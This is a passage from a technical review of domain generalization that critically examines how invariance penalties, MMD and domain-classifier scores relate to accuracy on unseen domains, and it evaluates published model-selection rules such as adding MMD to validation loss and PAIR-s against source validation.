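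Bae, Choi and Lee (2021), in *Meta-Learned Invariant Risk Minimization*, found the same mismatch. The IRMv1 penalty was close to zero whether they used 25,000, 12,500 or 6,250 images per training domain, but accuracy on the reversed domain fell from 66.9% to 58.5% when they cut the data from 25,000 images to 12,500. In *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation*, the IRMv1 penalty also approached zero over the last 50 epochs of training on Colored MNIST, while two modified versions had higher penalties and better test accuracy. These versions square each example's slope before averaging, so positive and negative slopes can't cancel, although a memorized example still adds almost nothing to the penalty.

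### What held-out data change

Measuring the penalty on held-out data from the training domains removes the direct effect of memorization, because the model hasn't seen those labels. If all its outputs have size m, the slope in a domain is

m × (error rate − 1/(1 + eᵐ))

The fraction is the error rate that the model's confidence implies. At m = 10 it is about 0.00005, so a model that is wrong on 10% of held-out inputs has a slope of about 1.

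The held-out penalty now mostly measures overconfidence, so it can rank models in the wrong order. Suppose two networks memorize the Colored MNIST training data with a margin of 10. On new images, one predicts from color and the other from shape. The last column gives the held-out penalty after choosing the multiplier that minimizes each network's pooled held-out loss.

| Network | Held-out error in the two domains | Training penalty | Held-out penalty | After rescaling |
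|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses color | 10%, 20% | 0.0000004 | 5.0 | 0.015 |
| Uses shape | 25%, 25% | 0.0000004 | 12.5 | 0 |

Without rescaling, the held-out penalty is lower for the color network, because the shape network makes more mistakes at the same confidence. Rescaling removes the overconfidence that the domains share and leaves the difference between domains, which is smaller for the shape network, the correct choice.

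Both networks reach 100% training accuracy. Their lower held-out accuracy shows that they have overfitted, but source validation still picks the color network, as in the two-bit problem.

### Too few training domains

Some models have a low penalty even with unlimited data, because a combination of spurious features can have the same relation to the label in every training domain. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) analyze this in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*. In their setting, the label is +1 or −1, and the features are normally distributed with means that change sign with the label. The stable features have the same distribution given the label in every domain, while the means and variances of the spurious features can differ between domains. The model's input is a linear mixture of all the features.

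They prove that success depends on whether there are more training domains than spurious features. If there are, then except in degenerate cases, a linear representation uses only stable features whenever the same non-zero classifier on top of it is optimal in every training domain. If there aren't, and the spurious features' mean vectors in the training domains are linearly independent, some representation uses spurious features and still has the same optimal classifier in every training domain. The resulting predictor also has a lower training loss than the best predictor that uses only stable features.

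For example, a model might use two spurious features with variance 1. Their means for inputs with label +1 are 2 and 1 in one training domain, and 1 and 2 in the other. Their sum has mean 3 and variance 2 in both domains. A classifier based on the sum is 98% accurate in each, and the IRM penalty, the risk variance and the within-class MMD can all be zero. In an unseen domain with means −2 and −1, the same classifier is wrong 98% of the time. A third training domain with means 1 and 1 would reveal the problem, because the sum would have mean 2 there, and no other nonzero weighting of the two features has the same mean in all three domains.

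Source validation accuracy makes the choice worse here, because it favors the sum if the stable features allow 84% accuracy. Rosenfeld and colleagues prove more generally that when the combined spurious features separate the classes well enough, a predictor that uses only those features satisfies the IRM constraint and makes fewer training errors than the best stable predictor.

They also ran a simulation with three stable features, which allowed 71.9% accuracy, and six spurious ones, which allowed 99.8%. With fewer than six training domains, IRM did about as badly as ERM when they reversed the spurious relations. With more than six, and in some runs with exactly six, it did far better. Even then, training often collapsed to the ERM solution unless they tuned the penalty weight and learning rate carefully.

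Bae and colleagues produced a similar failure with images. They gave Colored MNIST a second spurious feature, a small patch whose position was associated with the label. Color disagreed with the label for 10% of images in one training domain and 20% in the other, while the patch disagreed for 20% in the first and 10% in the second. They tested the networks on domains where the two features disagreed with the label equally often. The last row of the table gives the accuracy of a simple rule that follows color and patch when they agree, and shape when they don't.

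| Method | Both disagree for 10% | Both disagree for 20% | Both disagree for 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| IRMv1 | 93.5% | 86.4% | 13.4% |
| V-REx | 93.6% | 86.3% | 13.5% |
| Simple rule | 94.5% | 88.0% | 14.5% |

The networks' accuracies are close to what the simple rule would give. The rule treats color and patch alike, and swapping them turns one training domain into the other, so its predictions relate to the label in the same way in both domains. With suitable confidence levels, it has zero IRM penalty and zero risk variance. It would pass an exact test of invariance on the training domains, unlike the color-using predictors that Kamath and colleagues found, which satisfied only the scalar condition. It is also 91.5% accurate on those domains, against 75% for shape alone. Bae and colleagues' own method avoided the reversal but was only 54.5% accurate on the last domain.

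The training domains also need to differ enough. *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* reports a regression test with five stable inputs, five spurious inputs and two training domains that differ in noise level. With noise levels of 0.2 and 2, IRMv1 gave the spurious inputs an average squared weight of 0.21, when the correct weight is zero. With levels of 0.2 and 0.6, the average rose to 0.69.

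### Invariant only near the training data

A nonlinear model can ignore spurious features wherever there are training data and use them everywhere else. Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that such a model can have an invariance penalty near zero, however many training domains there are, unless those domains roughly cover the range of possible domains.

In the space of spurious features, each training domain has two clusters of inputs, one for each label. The construction draws a ball around each cluster. The representation keeps the stable features of every input and sets the spurious ones to zero only if the input is inside a ball. The final classifier uses ERM's weights throughout, so the model matches the best stable predictor inside the balls and ERM outside them.

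In high dimensions, nearly all points from a normal distribution lie at about the same distance from its center, so a ball with a slightly larger radius contains almost all of a cluster. With 100 spurious features of variance 1 and balls of radius 14, at most about one training example in 270,000 falls outside the balls. With 200 features and a radius of 20, at most one in 70 billion does. The IRM penalty shrinks with the square of the fraction of examples outside. With 100 features, the penalty is below 0.0000001 per domain if the clusters' centers are about 10 from the origin.

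The model behaves like ERM in an unseen domain whose cluster centers are far enough from all the training clusters. With 100 features and three training domains, a distance of 34 is enough to guarantee that the model matches ERM on at least 96.9% of inputs. A domain made by reversing the spurious relations of one training domain isn't far enough away, because its clusters lie in the same places with their labels exchanged, and the existing balls still cover them.

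ERM fails badly there only if two more conditions hold. Its weights on the spurious features must be useful in every training domain, and the new domain must reverse a combination of the training relations strongly enough to outweigh the stable features. When both hold, the model in this example is wrong on more than 94% of inputs.

No check of the finished model on the training domains would expose this, even with held-out data. Its accuracy, penalty, risk variance and discrepancy between training domains are almost the same as those of the best stable predictor. With unlabelled inputs from the new domain, a domain classifier could easily tell them from training inputs, because the new inputs' spurious features would no longer be zero in the representation. This would be a warning, but it wouldn't show whether the predictions were wrong.

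The theorem proves that such models exist, but it doesn't show that training finds them. Rosenfeld and colleagues argue that training may produce them instead of the truly invariant predictor, because using spurious features on the few examples outside the balls lowers the training loss. Lin and colleagues object that the construction needs a function that jumps at the edge of each ball, and that it is hard to verify whether the construction applies to the networks people use.

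### Features that fool only one domain classifier

Adversarial training makes features uninformative about the domain by training a domain classifier alongside the model. The classifier learns to identify the domain from the features, while the model learns features that make the classifier fail. If the classifier's accuracy is at chance level when training ends, the features may contain no information about the domain, or the classifier may just not have adapted to the latest features.

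Suppose a feature is 1 in one domain and 0 in the other, and the domain classifier uses a threshold of 0.5. If the model adds 2 to the feature in both domains, the values become 3 and 2. Both are above the threshold, so the classifier's accuracy drops to 50%. A new classifier with a threshold of 2.5 would be right every time.

Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, found this problem in text classifiers. They used adversarial training to remove information about writers' demographic characteristics, which play the role of domains here. The adversary's accuracy fell to chance on development data, but a new classifier trained to predict the characteristics from the finished features did substantially better on the same data. This happened across several tasks, characteristics and datasets. Elazar and Goldberg advise against relying on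 adversarial training to make features invariant.

The accuracy of the model's own predictions doesn't show whether its features identify the domain, since features that are useful for prediction can still do so. A score based on domain-classifier accuracy should therefore come from a new classifier, trained after the model's features are fixed.

Galstyan and colleagues limited such classifiers to linear functions to match the models' final layers. On their Colored MNIST, nearly every method made the training domains indistinguishable, including ERM, which does not penalize differences between domains. A new classifier could still tell an unseen domain from the training domains, and the models' error on the unseen domain was usually above 80%. The networks may have learned which colors stood for which digit in each training domain. Their features would then encode only the predicted digit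 and look alike across the training domains, but the networks would have no rule for the new colors.

Features can also be similar across training and unseen domains yet predict poorly. On Camelyon17, a set of tissue images from five hospitals, Galstyan and colleagues found that an unseen hospital was about as hard to distinguish by its features as the training hospitals were. The largest part of the better models' error arose because no linear classifier could use their features to separate tumor from normal tissue at the unseen hospital. This part of the error varied widely between training runs, but only after the features had become similar across hospitals.

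Galstyan and colleagues then took a network pretrained on ordinary photographs, froze its features and trained only the final classifier. The hospitals remained easy to tell apart, but error at the test hospital was 7.7%, compared with 28.7% for a network trained from scratch. The two networks also differed in architecture and pretraining, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of domain information. The researchers say the causal link is unclear.

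## Measured correlation with accuracy on new domains

A model can have a low score and still fail on a new domain, but the counterexamples don't show how common such models are among ordinary candidates. Measuring this requires many trained models with known accuracy on a hidden domain. Vedantam and colleagues ran the largest such test in 2021, and no later study seems to have replaced it.

### Twelve thousand ERM models

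Vedantam and colleagues trained their roughly 12,000 ERM models on PACS, VLCS and RotatedMNIST, whose domains are handwritten digits rotated by different angles. For each choice of training domains, they drew 100 random hyperparameter settings, varying the learning rate and batch size, and on PACS and VLCS also the weight decay and dropout. They trained every model for 5,000 steps and kept the last checkpoint. They used half of each hidden domain's data, without labels, to compute the measures and the other half to compute the model's error.

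The table gives the Spearman correlation between each measure and the error on the hidden domain, averaged over conditions (combinations of dataset and domains). The last two columns give the correlation when the measure is combined with source validation error, using either one formula for all conditions or a separate formula for each.

| Measure | Alone | With source error, one formula | With source error, separate formulas |
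|---|---|---|---|
| Source validation error | 0.712 | – | – |
| Entropy on target inputs | 0.734 | 0.777 | 0.812 |
| Gaussian MMD | 0.283 | 0.560 | 0.829 |
| Mean-covariance MMD | 0.100 | 0.733 | 0.808 |
| Domain classifier (train) | 0.151 | 0.360 | 0.753 |
| Distance in the 2010 bound (train) | 0.154 | 0.336 | 0.772 |

On its own, source validation error predicted target error far better than any discrepancy measure. Only entropy on the target inputs, which measures how uncertain the model's predictions are, did better than source validation error, and only slightly.

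All the discrepancy measures in the study compare training data with inputs from the hidden domain. The study therefore has no results for discrepancy between training domains, the only kind that can be computed without data from the new domain. Its set of about 40 measures also excludes the IRM penalty and risk variance.

The Ben-David bound suggests adding the distance to the source error. With the domain-classifier distance, the sum had a correlation of 0.027, against 0.712 for source error alone. Both terms have equal weight in the sum, so large differences in distance can outweigh small differences in source error. Adding the joint error, which requires target labels, raised the correlation to only 0.215.

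These distances also count differences that don't affect accuracy. *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2026) gives the example of a single pixel that flips between training and test data.

### How they computed the measures

The supplement to Vedantam and colleagues' paper defines the "(train)" measure as the domain classifier's accuracy on the samples used to fit it. The ordinary measure is its accuracy on held-out samples. The classifier is linear and uses the network's last-layer features. When all training domains count as one source, the correlation is 0.107 for the "(train)" version and 0.049 for the held-out version. When each training domain is compared with the target separately and the results are averaged, the correlations are 0.151 and 0.105. The table's figure, 0.151, is the most favorable of the four, and it comes from a version in which memorizing samples also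 raises the classifier's accuracy.

The low values for the ordinary domain classifier are probably not due to sampling noise. When Vedantam and colleagues recomputed the measure on random subsets of the data for ten models, its average was about 22 times its standard deviation on both VLCS and RotatedMNIST. The distance in the 2010 bound was much noisier, with a ratio of 2 to 3 on RotatedMNIST.

The supplement also corrects the table's last row. The correlation of 0.154 is for the sum of that distance and source error, while the distance alone has a correlation of 0.046.

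Gaussian MMD sums kernels of fixed widths, so it depends on the scale of each model's features. Mean-covariance MMD adds the squared difference between the domains' means to the squared difference between their covariances. Doubling every feature value multiplies the first term by 4 and the second by 16. Differences in feature scale between models may therefore explain some of the weakness of both measures.

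Vedantam and colleagues made every correlation in the table positive by multiplying each measure by +1 or −1, so a value of 0.05 may mean that the measure has no relation to error. For the path norm, they had to use the opposite of the sign usually expected, because models with larger norms had lower error. Someone choosing a model has to know the direction of the correlation in advance. The direction was consistent across the three datasets for Gaussian MMD and for the "(train)" domain classifier, but the strength of the classifier's correlation varied greatly.

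### Why the abstract calls MMD a good predictor

The abstract lists maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) among the "good predictors" of how well ERM models generalize. Gaussian MMD alone has a correlation of only 0.283. The main support for the claim is the value of 0.829 for Gaussian MMD in the last column of the table.

The formula for the combined measures is

predicted target error = a × source error + b × measure

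Vedantam and colleagues fitted a and b on 70% of the data and tested the formula on the other 30%. When each condition has its own formula, Gaussian MMD can have a large weight in one condition and almost none in another. Fitting these weights requires knowing many models' errors on the target domain. With 100 models, someone would need the errors of about 70, and could then use the best of those 70 without the formula.

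With one formula for all conditions, adding Gaussian MMD to source error lowers the correlation from 0.712 to 0.560. This may be because MMD in the formula separates easy conditions from hard ones. For example, if MMD is about 0.2 in conditions where the average error is 10% and about 0.6 where it is 50%, a formula that adds one percentage point of error for every 0.01 of MMD fits those averages. But it also predicts a five-point difference in error between two models with MMDs of 0.20 and 0.25 on the same domain, and that difference may not exist.

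With one formula, mean-covariance MMD did slightly better than source error, at 0.733 against 0.712. A formula that combined source error with both kinds of MMD, two entropy measures and a measure called sharpness reached 0.804. These are the best results for using discrepancy as one input among several, but they depend on weights fitted to known target errors and don't support choosing the model with the lowest MMD. Vedantam and colleagues say their aim was to guide future theory, not to produce a measure for practical use.

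They also trained 3,000 models on VLCS with CORAL, a method that makes the means and covariances of the features similar across training domains. Most measures performed about as they had for ERM, except the two kinds of MMD and the measures of sensitivity to small input changes. Since CORAL reduces differences much like those that MMD measures, training with it may have changed what MMD can predict.

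### Ranking domains and ranking models

Researchers can use a discrepancy score to predict which of several domains will be hardest for one model, or which of several models will do best on one domain. Model selection requires the second kind of prediction, and a score that does well at the first may not do well at the second.

Suppose 100 models are tested on an easy domain and a hard one, and every model has a higher error on the hard domain than any model has on the easy one. Source error ranks the models perfectly within each domain, but each model has the same source error for both. A discrepancy score is higher for the hard domain, but within each domain it is the same for every model.

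| Score | Correlation within each domain | Correlation over all 200 results |
|---|---|---|
| Source error | 1 | 0.50 |
| Discrepancy | undefined, since all models tie | 0.87 |

The discrepancy score looks better when the results are pooled, though it is useless for choosing a model.

Some of Vedantam and colleagues' correlations probably involve this kind of pooling. On RotatedMNIST, entropy on the target inputs had a correlation of 0.853, against 0.744 for source error. They explain the gap by noting that models trained on digits turned by 30 to 75 degrees do better on digits turned by 15 degrees than on upright ones. Entropy can reflect this difference, but source error can't. This explanation makes sense only if the correlation was computed across both test domains. Pooling could also account for some of the 0.829 correlation for Gaussian MMD. On PACS and VLCS, source error had a higher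 correlation than entropy.

The clearest evidence for discrepancy scores comes from ranking domains. In *Assessing Domain Gap for Continual Domain Adaptation in Object Detection*, Doan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) trained object detectors under one set of conditions and tested them under others. One detector, trained to find boats in video-game images of clear days, had an average precision (a standard accuracy score for detectors) of 94.5% on overcast images from around noon but 85.0% on those from 2 to 3 a.m. Another, trained on driving scenes from clear days, scored 60.9% in daytime snow and 43.7% on rainy nights.

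A larger domain gap went with a larger drop in precision under all three measures of the gap, one of which was MMD with a linear kernel. The paper compared the pattern of gaps with the pattern of drops using a measure of how different two distributions are, but did not report a correlation.

When comparing models, one network can show a larger distance between domains just because its features are larger. Using one detector avoids this problem because its features are on the same scale in every domain. The distances still weren't comparable between datasets. MMD reached about 5 million on the video-game images but only 1 million on the driving scenes.

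Doan and colleagues used the gap to decide when to retrain a detector on new conditions. They measured it with a covariance-based distance and set the thresholds by hand. On both the video-game images and the driving scenes, retraining only when the gap exceeded the threshold saved about 58% of the energy and lowered precision by less than one point. Deciding when to retrain is a useful application, but it is a different task from choosing between two detectors for rainy nights.

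### Parts of the error on a new domain

Galstyan and colleagues compared domain information with error for seven training algorithms: ERM, IRM, CORAL, GroupDRO, a domain-adversarial network, a method that penalizes large outputs, and HSIC, which penalizes statistical dependence between features and domain. They used the Camelyon17 tissue images and their own version of Colored MNIST, and varied the strength of each penalty from 0.1 to 15.

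The main distinguishability measure is the accuracy of a linear domain classifier minus the accuracy of random guessing. One version uses only the training domains, a second also includes unseen domains, and a third compares domains within each class.

They also split the error on the unseen domain into four parts. Underfitting is the error on the training domains. Inseparability is the increase in error when the best linear classifier for the unseen domain replaces the model's own and is tested on that domain. Misalignment is the further increase when a single linear classifier has to work for both the training and unseen domains. Classifier non-invariance is the remaining increase when the model's own classifier is used instead.

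The paper reports how large each part was in different models, not how many models had each kind of failure.

| Part of the error | Colored MNIST | Camelyon17 |
|---|---|---|
| Underfitting | Near zero for most models | Large with strong penalties |
| Inseparability | Near zero for most models | Always present, and largest in the better models |
| Misalignment | Often large | Present mainly early in training |
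| Classifier non-invariance | Often large | Largest early in training at the test hospital |

The total error can hide changes in these parts. In one Colored MNIST run with a weak HSIC penalty, the error on the unseen domain stayed above 70%. At first this error was mostly underfitting, which the other three parts replaced over time.

Distinguishability between the training domains was close to zero for nearly all the Colored MNIST models, so it could hardly rank them. With unseen inputs included, its correlation with error was 0.52 for CORAL and 0.05 for HSIC, and there was no correlation on Camelyon17. These correlations include checkpoints from every epoch, many from the same run, so they rest on less independent evidence than the number of points suggests.

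The correlation was so low for HSIC because the strongest penalties made the features collapse, which raised the error while distinguishability stayed low.

*Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) reports the same pattern on one split of PACS, in an experiment with six penalty weights from 0 to 10. As the weight increased, the within-class discrepancy between domains fell, as did the accuracy of a domain classifier applied within each class. Accuracy on the target domain peaked at a weight of 0.01 and then dropped sharply. At a weight of 10, the discrepancy was almost gone but target accuracy had collapsed, so choosing the model with the lowest discrepancy would select this one.

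Galstyan and colleagues prove that a model makes no errors on an unseen domain if it makes no training errors and the features within each class have the same distribution in the training and unseen domains. This is because its classifier correctly labels all the features that occur in training, and the unseen domain contains no others. Checking the condition on features requires labels from the unseen domain, and the theorem doesn't cover how error changes when the distributions are only close.

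Ranking models was also hard with labelled data from another unseen domain. On Colored MNIST, the correlation between validation-domain and test-domain accuracy ranged from 0.31 for the domain-adversarial network to 0.98 for HSIC. On Camelyon17 there was almost no correlation, so domain distinguishability may have failed there as much because of the two hospitals as because of the measure itself.

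### Feature distance in graph networks

The best recent results for MMD come from Niv and Rabin, who trained 21 graph classifiers by combining seven training algorithms with three architectures. One architecture passes messages between neighboring nodes, one uses attention across the whole graph, and the third does both. They tested the models on four shifts: digit color, the size of synthetic graphs, the base structure of those graphs, and sentence length. For each model, they measured the MMD between its last-layer features on test data from the training distribution and on the shifted test data.

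They do not report correlations, but their published figures imply the Spearman correlations below. A negative value for MMD means models with a lower MMD tended to be more accurate on the shifted data. The last column shows how well accuracy on the training distribution ranked the same models.

| Shift | MMD, all 21 models | MMD, message passing | MMD, attention | MMD, hybrid | Training-distribution accuracy, all 21 |
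|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Color | −0.67 | −0.89 | +0.14 | −0.59 | 0.61 |
| Graph size | −0.94 | −0.43 | −0.75 | −0.50 | 0.58 |
| Base structure | −0.90 | −0.71 | −0.64 | −0.61 | 0.71 |
| Sentence length | −0.49 | −0.46 | −0.40 | −0.41 | −0.41 |

MMD ranked the 21 models better than training-distribution accuracy did on every shift. On the sentence-length shift, training-distribution accuracy was negatively correlated with accuracy on the new domain, because the message-passing models were the most accurate on the training distribution but mostly did worse than the others on the shifted sentences. These results support the ranking claim, provided that unlabelled inputs from the new domain are available.

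Much of the correlation comes from differences between architectures. On graph size, all seven message-passing models had higher MMD and lower accuracy than the other 14. Within a single architecture, 11 of the 12 correlations still have the expected sign, but each is based on only seven models, so only the correlation of −0.89 is statistically significant at the 5% level.

A single training algorithm can also account for much of the correlation. On sentence length, the V-REx model had the highest MMD and the lowest accuracy in every architecture. Without those three models, the correlations within architectures shrink to between −0.14 and −0.03. The V-REx models also had the lowest training-distribution accuracy in their architectures, so ordinary validation would have flagged them too.

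When training targets the differences that a score measures, as domain-adversarial training does, a better score may not mean higher accuracy. On the color shift, domain-adversarial training gave the lowest MMD in each architecture, tying with two other methods in the hybrid. Its accuracy was the highest of all the algorithms with message passing, the lowest with attention and the second lowest in the hybrid. Niv and Rabin also found cases where MMD differed but accuracy hardly did. On the base-structure shift, the hybrid models trained with ERM and CORAL had MMDs of 0.052 and 0.094, but both were about 92.2% accurate. They recommend reporting MMD alongside accuracy and a measure of how well the features separate the classes.

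Other recent work predicts accuracy from different signals. *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals* (2025) evaluates and ranks models on unlabelled test data by how confident their predictions are and how widely they spread across the classes. *ODP-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for predicting accuracy under distribution shift, cites predictors based on gradients, output size and how well the features separate. Using confidence is consistent with Vedantam and colleagues' results, where entropy on target inputs predicted error much better than either kind of MMD.

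## Selection rules that use the scores, and their benchmark results

A score that correlates with accuracy on new domains may still pick a poor model, so researchers have also tested complete selection rules by comparing the chosen model's accuracy on a hidden domain with that of the model chosen by validation on the source domains. The published rules combine the penalty or discrepancy with validation loss or accuracy, which makes it harder to tell how much the score itself contributes.

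### Adding MMD to the validation loss

Lyu, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *A principled approach to model validation in domain generalization*, add the MMD between training domains to the validation loss. Albuquerque and colleagues had earlier selected models by a loss that included a discrepancy term, but Lyu and colleagues could not tell from the paper or the code how the two terms were balanced. Their own rule has three steps:

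1. Hold out 20% of each training domain. Every 100 or 300 training steps, record the cross-entropy loss on these data and the MMD between the domains' features.
2. For each hyperparameter setting, rank the checkpoints by loss and keep those between the 5th and 50th percentiles.
3. From the checkpoints that remain, choose the one with the lowest value of 0.8 × loss + 0.2 × MMD.

They chose the weight of 0.2 by judgment and report that values from 0.1 to 0.3 work about as well. They tested the rule on twelve training algorithms from DomainBed, which did not include ERM. For PACS and VLCS they averaged accuracy over four hidden domains, and for Colored MNIST they hid only the domain with color noise 0.9. The means below are calculated from their results for each algorithm.

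| Dataset | Algorithms improved | Mean, source validation | Mean, new rule | Largest gain | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 7 of 12 | 84.4% | 84.0% | 2.0 | 4.4 |
| VLCS | 8 of 12 | 78.0% | 78.5% | 3.2 | 2.5 |
| Colored MNIST | 9 of 12 | 10.2% | 11.4% | 5.4 | 0.5 |

On PACS the rule beats source validation more often than it loses to it, but its mean is lower because of three losses of 2.6 to 4.4 points. The paper gives no error bars. Even nine wins out of twelve are weak evidence, since twelve fair coin tosses give nine or more heads 7% of the time.

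On Colored MNIST, the best model the rule chose was 15.6% accurate, while a model that always predicts the same class would score about 50%. The two-bit problem suggests why MMD doesn't help. The rule uses DomainBed's MMD, which compares features without regard to class, so it is zero both for a model that uses only color and for one that uses only shape. The rule therefore picks the model with the lower loss. With well-chosen confidence levels, the loss is 0.42 for the color model and 0.56 for the shape model. For the rule to prefer the shape model, the color model's MMD would have to be higher than the shape model's by four times the difference in loss, or about 0.56.

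The small gains on Colored MNIST may come from a part of the rule other than MMD. Unlike source validation, the rule uses loss instead of accuracy and filters the checkpoints, in addition to using MMD. The filter could explain the gains because it discards the checkpoints with the lowest loss, which on Colored MNIST probably rely most on color. Lyu and colleagues did not test the filter without the MMD term.

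In the 540 training runs that Liu and colleagues studied, choosing the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss instead of the highest validation accuracy lowered hidden-domain accuracy by 0.7 points on PACS and by 0.5 points on OfficeHome, a dataset of everyday objects in four visual styles. It left accuracy almost unchanged on TerraIncognita, which has photographs of wild animals from four camera sites.

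The filter in Lyu and colleagues' rule ranks checkpoints only against others with the same setting, so it doesn't exclude settings in which training failed. Some checkpoints from the collapsed setting in *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* would still pass, and the loss term would have to reject them. On PACS, a model that gives all seven classes equal probability has a loss of 1.95 and scores 1.56 if its MMD is zero. A model with a loss of 0.3 would score worse only if its MMD were above about 6.6. Lyu and colleagues found that MMD was usually about as large as the loss, so the loss term should normally be enough to reject collapsed models.

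### What the trade-off theorem supports

Lyu and colleagues justify the rule with a theorem about the smallest discrepancy that any representation can achieve when its training risk (average loss) must stay below a limit. They prove that, for a fixed final classifier and a convex measure of discrepancy, this minimum never rises as the limit is relaxed and is a convex function of the limit. The first result is true almost by definition, since a looser limit allows every representation that a stricter one does.

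They conclude that "it is impossible to achieve the minimum of these two objectives simultaneously". This doesn't follow, because a function that never rises can be flat. For example, if the unseen domain has the same distribution as the training data, every representation has zero discrepancy, so the one with the lowest risk minimizes both objectives.

In the two-bit problem, there is a trade-off between error and discrepancy only while the error limit is below 25%. In that range, the model has to use color, so its features and labels will be related differently in the test domain. Once the limit reaches 25%, the model can rely on the stable bit alone, and the discrepancy is zero. Accepting more error brings no further benefit, so the theorem doesn't show that a model with a higher loss is a better choice.

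The proof of convexity also assumes that, for any two representations, some third representation produces the average of their feature distributions. This is true if representations can be random, as in the rate-distortion theory from which Lyu and colleagues took the method. An ordinary network gives each input one fixed set of features, so it generally can't produce such an average.

A larger problem is that the theorem concerns the discrepancy between the training data and the unseen domain in the joint distribution of features and labels, while the rule measures only the discrepancy in features between training domains. For the color bit, the theorem's discrepancy is large and the rule's is zero.

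### Variation within each class

Comparing features within each class makes the color bit's variation visible. Ye, Xie and colleagues (2021) base a selection rule on this kind of comparison in *Towards a Theoretical Framework of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*. They define a feature's variation as the largest distance between its distributions in any two domains for any one class. A model's variation is the largest variation of any weighted combination of its features, with the weight vector scaled to length 1. Combinations matter because two features can each have the same distribution in two domains but rise together in one and move in opposite directions in the other.

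The theory assumes that if an informative feature has variation v across the training domains, its variation across all domains is at most s(v), where s is called the expansion function. A feature is informative if it separates the classes sufficiently well in every training domain. Since s(v) must approach zero as v does, an informative feature that doesn't vary across the training domains can't vary across all domains either.

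In the two-bit problem, the stable bit's variation is 0. The color bit's variation equals the largest difference in color noise, which is 0.1 in training and 0.8 once the test domain is included. The expansion function therefore has to multiply variation by at least 8, a factor nobody could work out from the training domains alone.

For some problems no expansion function exists. Ye and colleagues give the example of training domains in which one class always has a red background and the other always has a blue one. Color has zero variation across these domains within each class, but the relation between color and class could be reversed in a new domain.

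If an expansion function does exist, they prove that a model's loss in the worst domain overall can exceed its loss in the worst training domain by at most an amount proportional to

s(v)^(α²/(α + d)²)

Here v is the model's variation, d is the number of features and α describes how smooth and concentrated the feature distributions are. This bound is of little use for a large network. With α = 1 and the 2,048 features in their experiments, the exponent is about 0.0000002, and raising an s(v) of 0.01 to that power gives 0.999999. For models whose final classifier is linear, they also prove a bound proportional to s(v), under an additional condition on the loss, which gives better support for preferring models with low variation.

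The selection rule favors high validation accuracy and low variation, and the weight given to variation strongly affects which model it chooses. In the two-bit problem, the color model's accuracy is 10 percentage points higher than the shape model's, and its variation is 0.1 higher. A rule that subtracts a multiple of variation from accuracy therefore chooses the shape model only if the multiple is greater than 1. The factor of 8 would justify a larger multiple, but that factor depends on the unseen domain.

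Ye and colleagues compared their rule with source validation on PACS, VLCS and OfficeHome. They trained networks with ERM, CORAL, GroupDRO, IRM and Mixup, which blends training examples, and ran each hyperparameter setting five times. The models their rule selected had higher average accuracy on all three datasets. Their *Supplementary Materials for "Towards a Theoretical Framework of Out-of-Distribution Generalization"* (2021) also reports that on Colored MNIST, models with lower variation tended to be more accurate on new domains, while models with higher validation accuracy tended to be less accurate. One would hope for this result from a score that compares features within each class, though Colored MNIST was built so that the color relation varies visibly between training domains.

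### Selecting by invariance penalties

In *Pareto Invariant Risk Minimization*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2022) propose a selection rule, PAIR-s, that uses penalties such as the IRM penalty. The accompanying training method combines the training loss, the IRM penalty and risk variance. They added risk variance because it detects the predictors in the two-bit problem that use color but have zero IRM penalty. They prove that in every two-bit problem, requiring both the IRM penalty and risk variance to be zero leaves only truly invariant predictors, including the zero predictor.

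The IRM penalty was kept because risk variance gives a weak training signal when the training domains are similar. In a version of Colored MNIST with the two color-noise levels moved closer together, V-REx's accuracy fell more sharply than IRMv1's.

With all three quantities, the PAIR-s score is

a × loss + b × IRM penalty + c × risk variance

where the weights add up to 1. The published algorithm selects the highest score, which would favor large losses and penalties, so the terms presumably need a minus sign. To set the weights, Chen and colleagues estimated the relative sizes of the losses and penalties from earlier runs, then increased the relative weight of the penalties by a factor of 100. The penalties therefore mostly decide between candidates that pass the filters. The rule works as follows:

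1. In each run, consider only the last few logged checkpoints (five for Colored MNIST, ten for PACS and TerraIncognita) and keep the one with the best score.
2. Find the lowest and highest source validation accuracy among the kept checkpoints, and discard those below the halfway point.
3. Choose the remaining checkpoint with the best score.

The first step excludes untrained networks, and the second is meant to exclude models that have learned too little. Suppose the runs on Colored MNIST range from a constant model with 50% validation accuracy to a color model with 85%. The threshold is then 67.5%, so a shape model with 75% passes and the constant model fails. But if the worst run scored 70%, the threshold would be 77.5% and the shape model would fail. Whether the rule can choose the best candidate may therefore depend on the worst run's accuracy.

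In the DomainBed experiments, PAIR-s used only quantities each training algorithm already computes. For IRM, these were the loss and the IRM penalty, without risk variance. For Fishr, they were the loss and a penalty on differences in gradient variance between domains. The table gives accuracy in percent when the validation data come from the training domains. The last two columns show the hidden domain with the lowest accuracy under each rule.

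| Dataset | Training | Average, source validation | Average, PAIR-s | Worst domain, source validation | Worst domain, PAIR-s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | IRM | 51.6 | 52.2 | 9.9 | 24.2 |
| Colored MNIST | Fishr | 51.8 | 54.2 | 9.9 | 22.6 |
| PACS | IRM | 83.5 | 85.1 | 73.1 | 80.4 |
| PACS | Fishr | 85.6 | 85.6 | 79.1 | 80.2 |
| TerraIncognita | IRM | 44.9 | 41.1 | 35.6 | 37.0 |
| TerraIncognita | Fishr | 47.0 | 47.7 | 40.4 | 40.7 |

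Chen and colleagues emphasize the worst domain, where the gains are larger. On Colored MNIST, PAIR-s raised IRM's accuracy by 14.3 points when the 0.9 domain was held out, but lowered it by 4.9 and 7.8 points when each of the other two was held out. Accuracy on the 0.9 domain, the hardest, was still 24.2%, well below chance. Selecting models with labelled data from that domain gave IRM an average accuracy of 59.4%, so PAIR-s closed less than a third of the gap to that figure.

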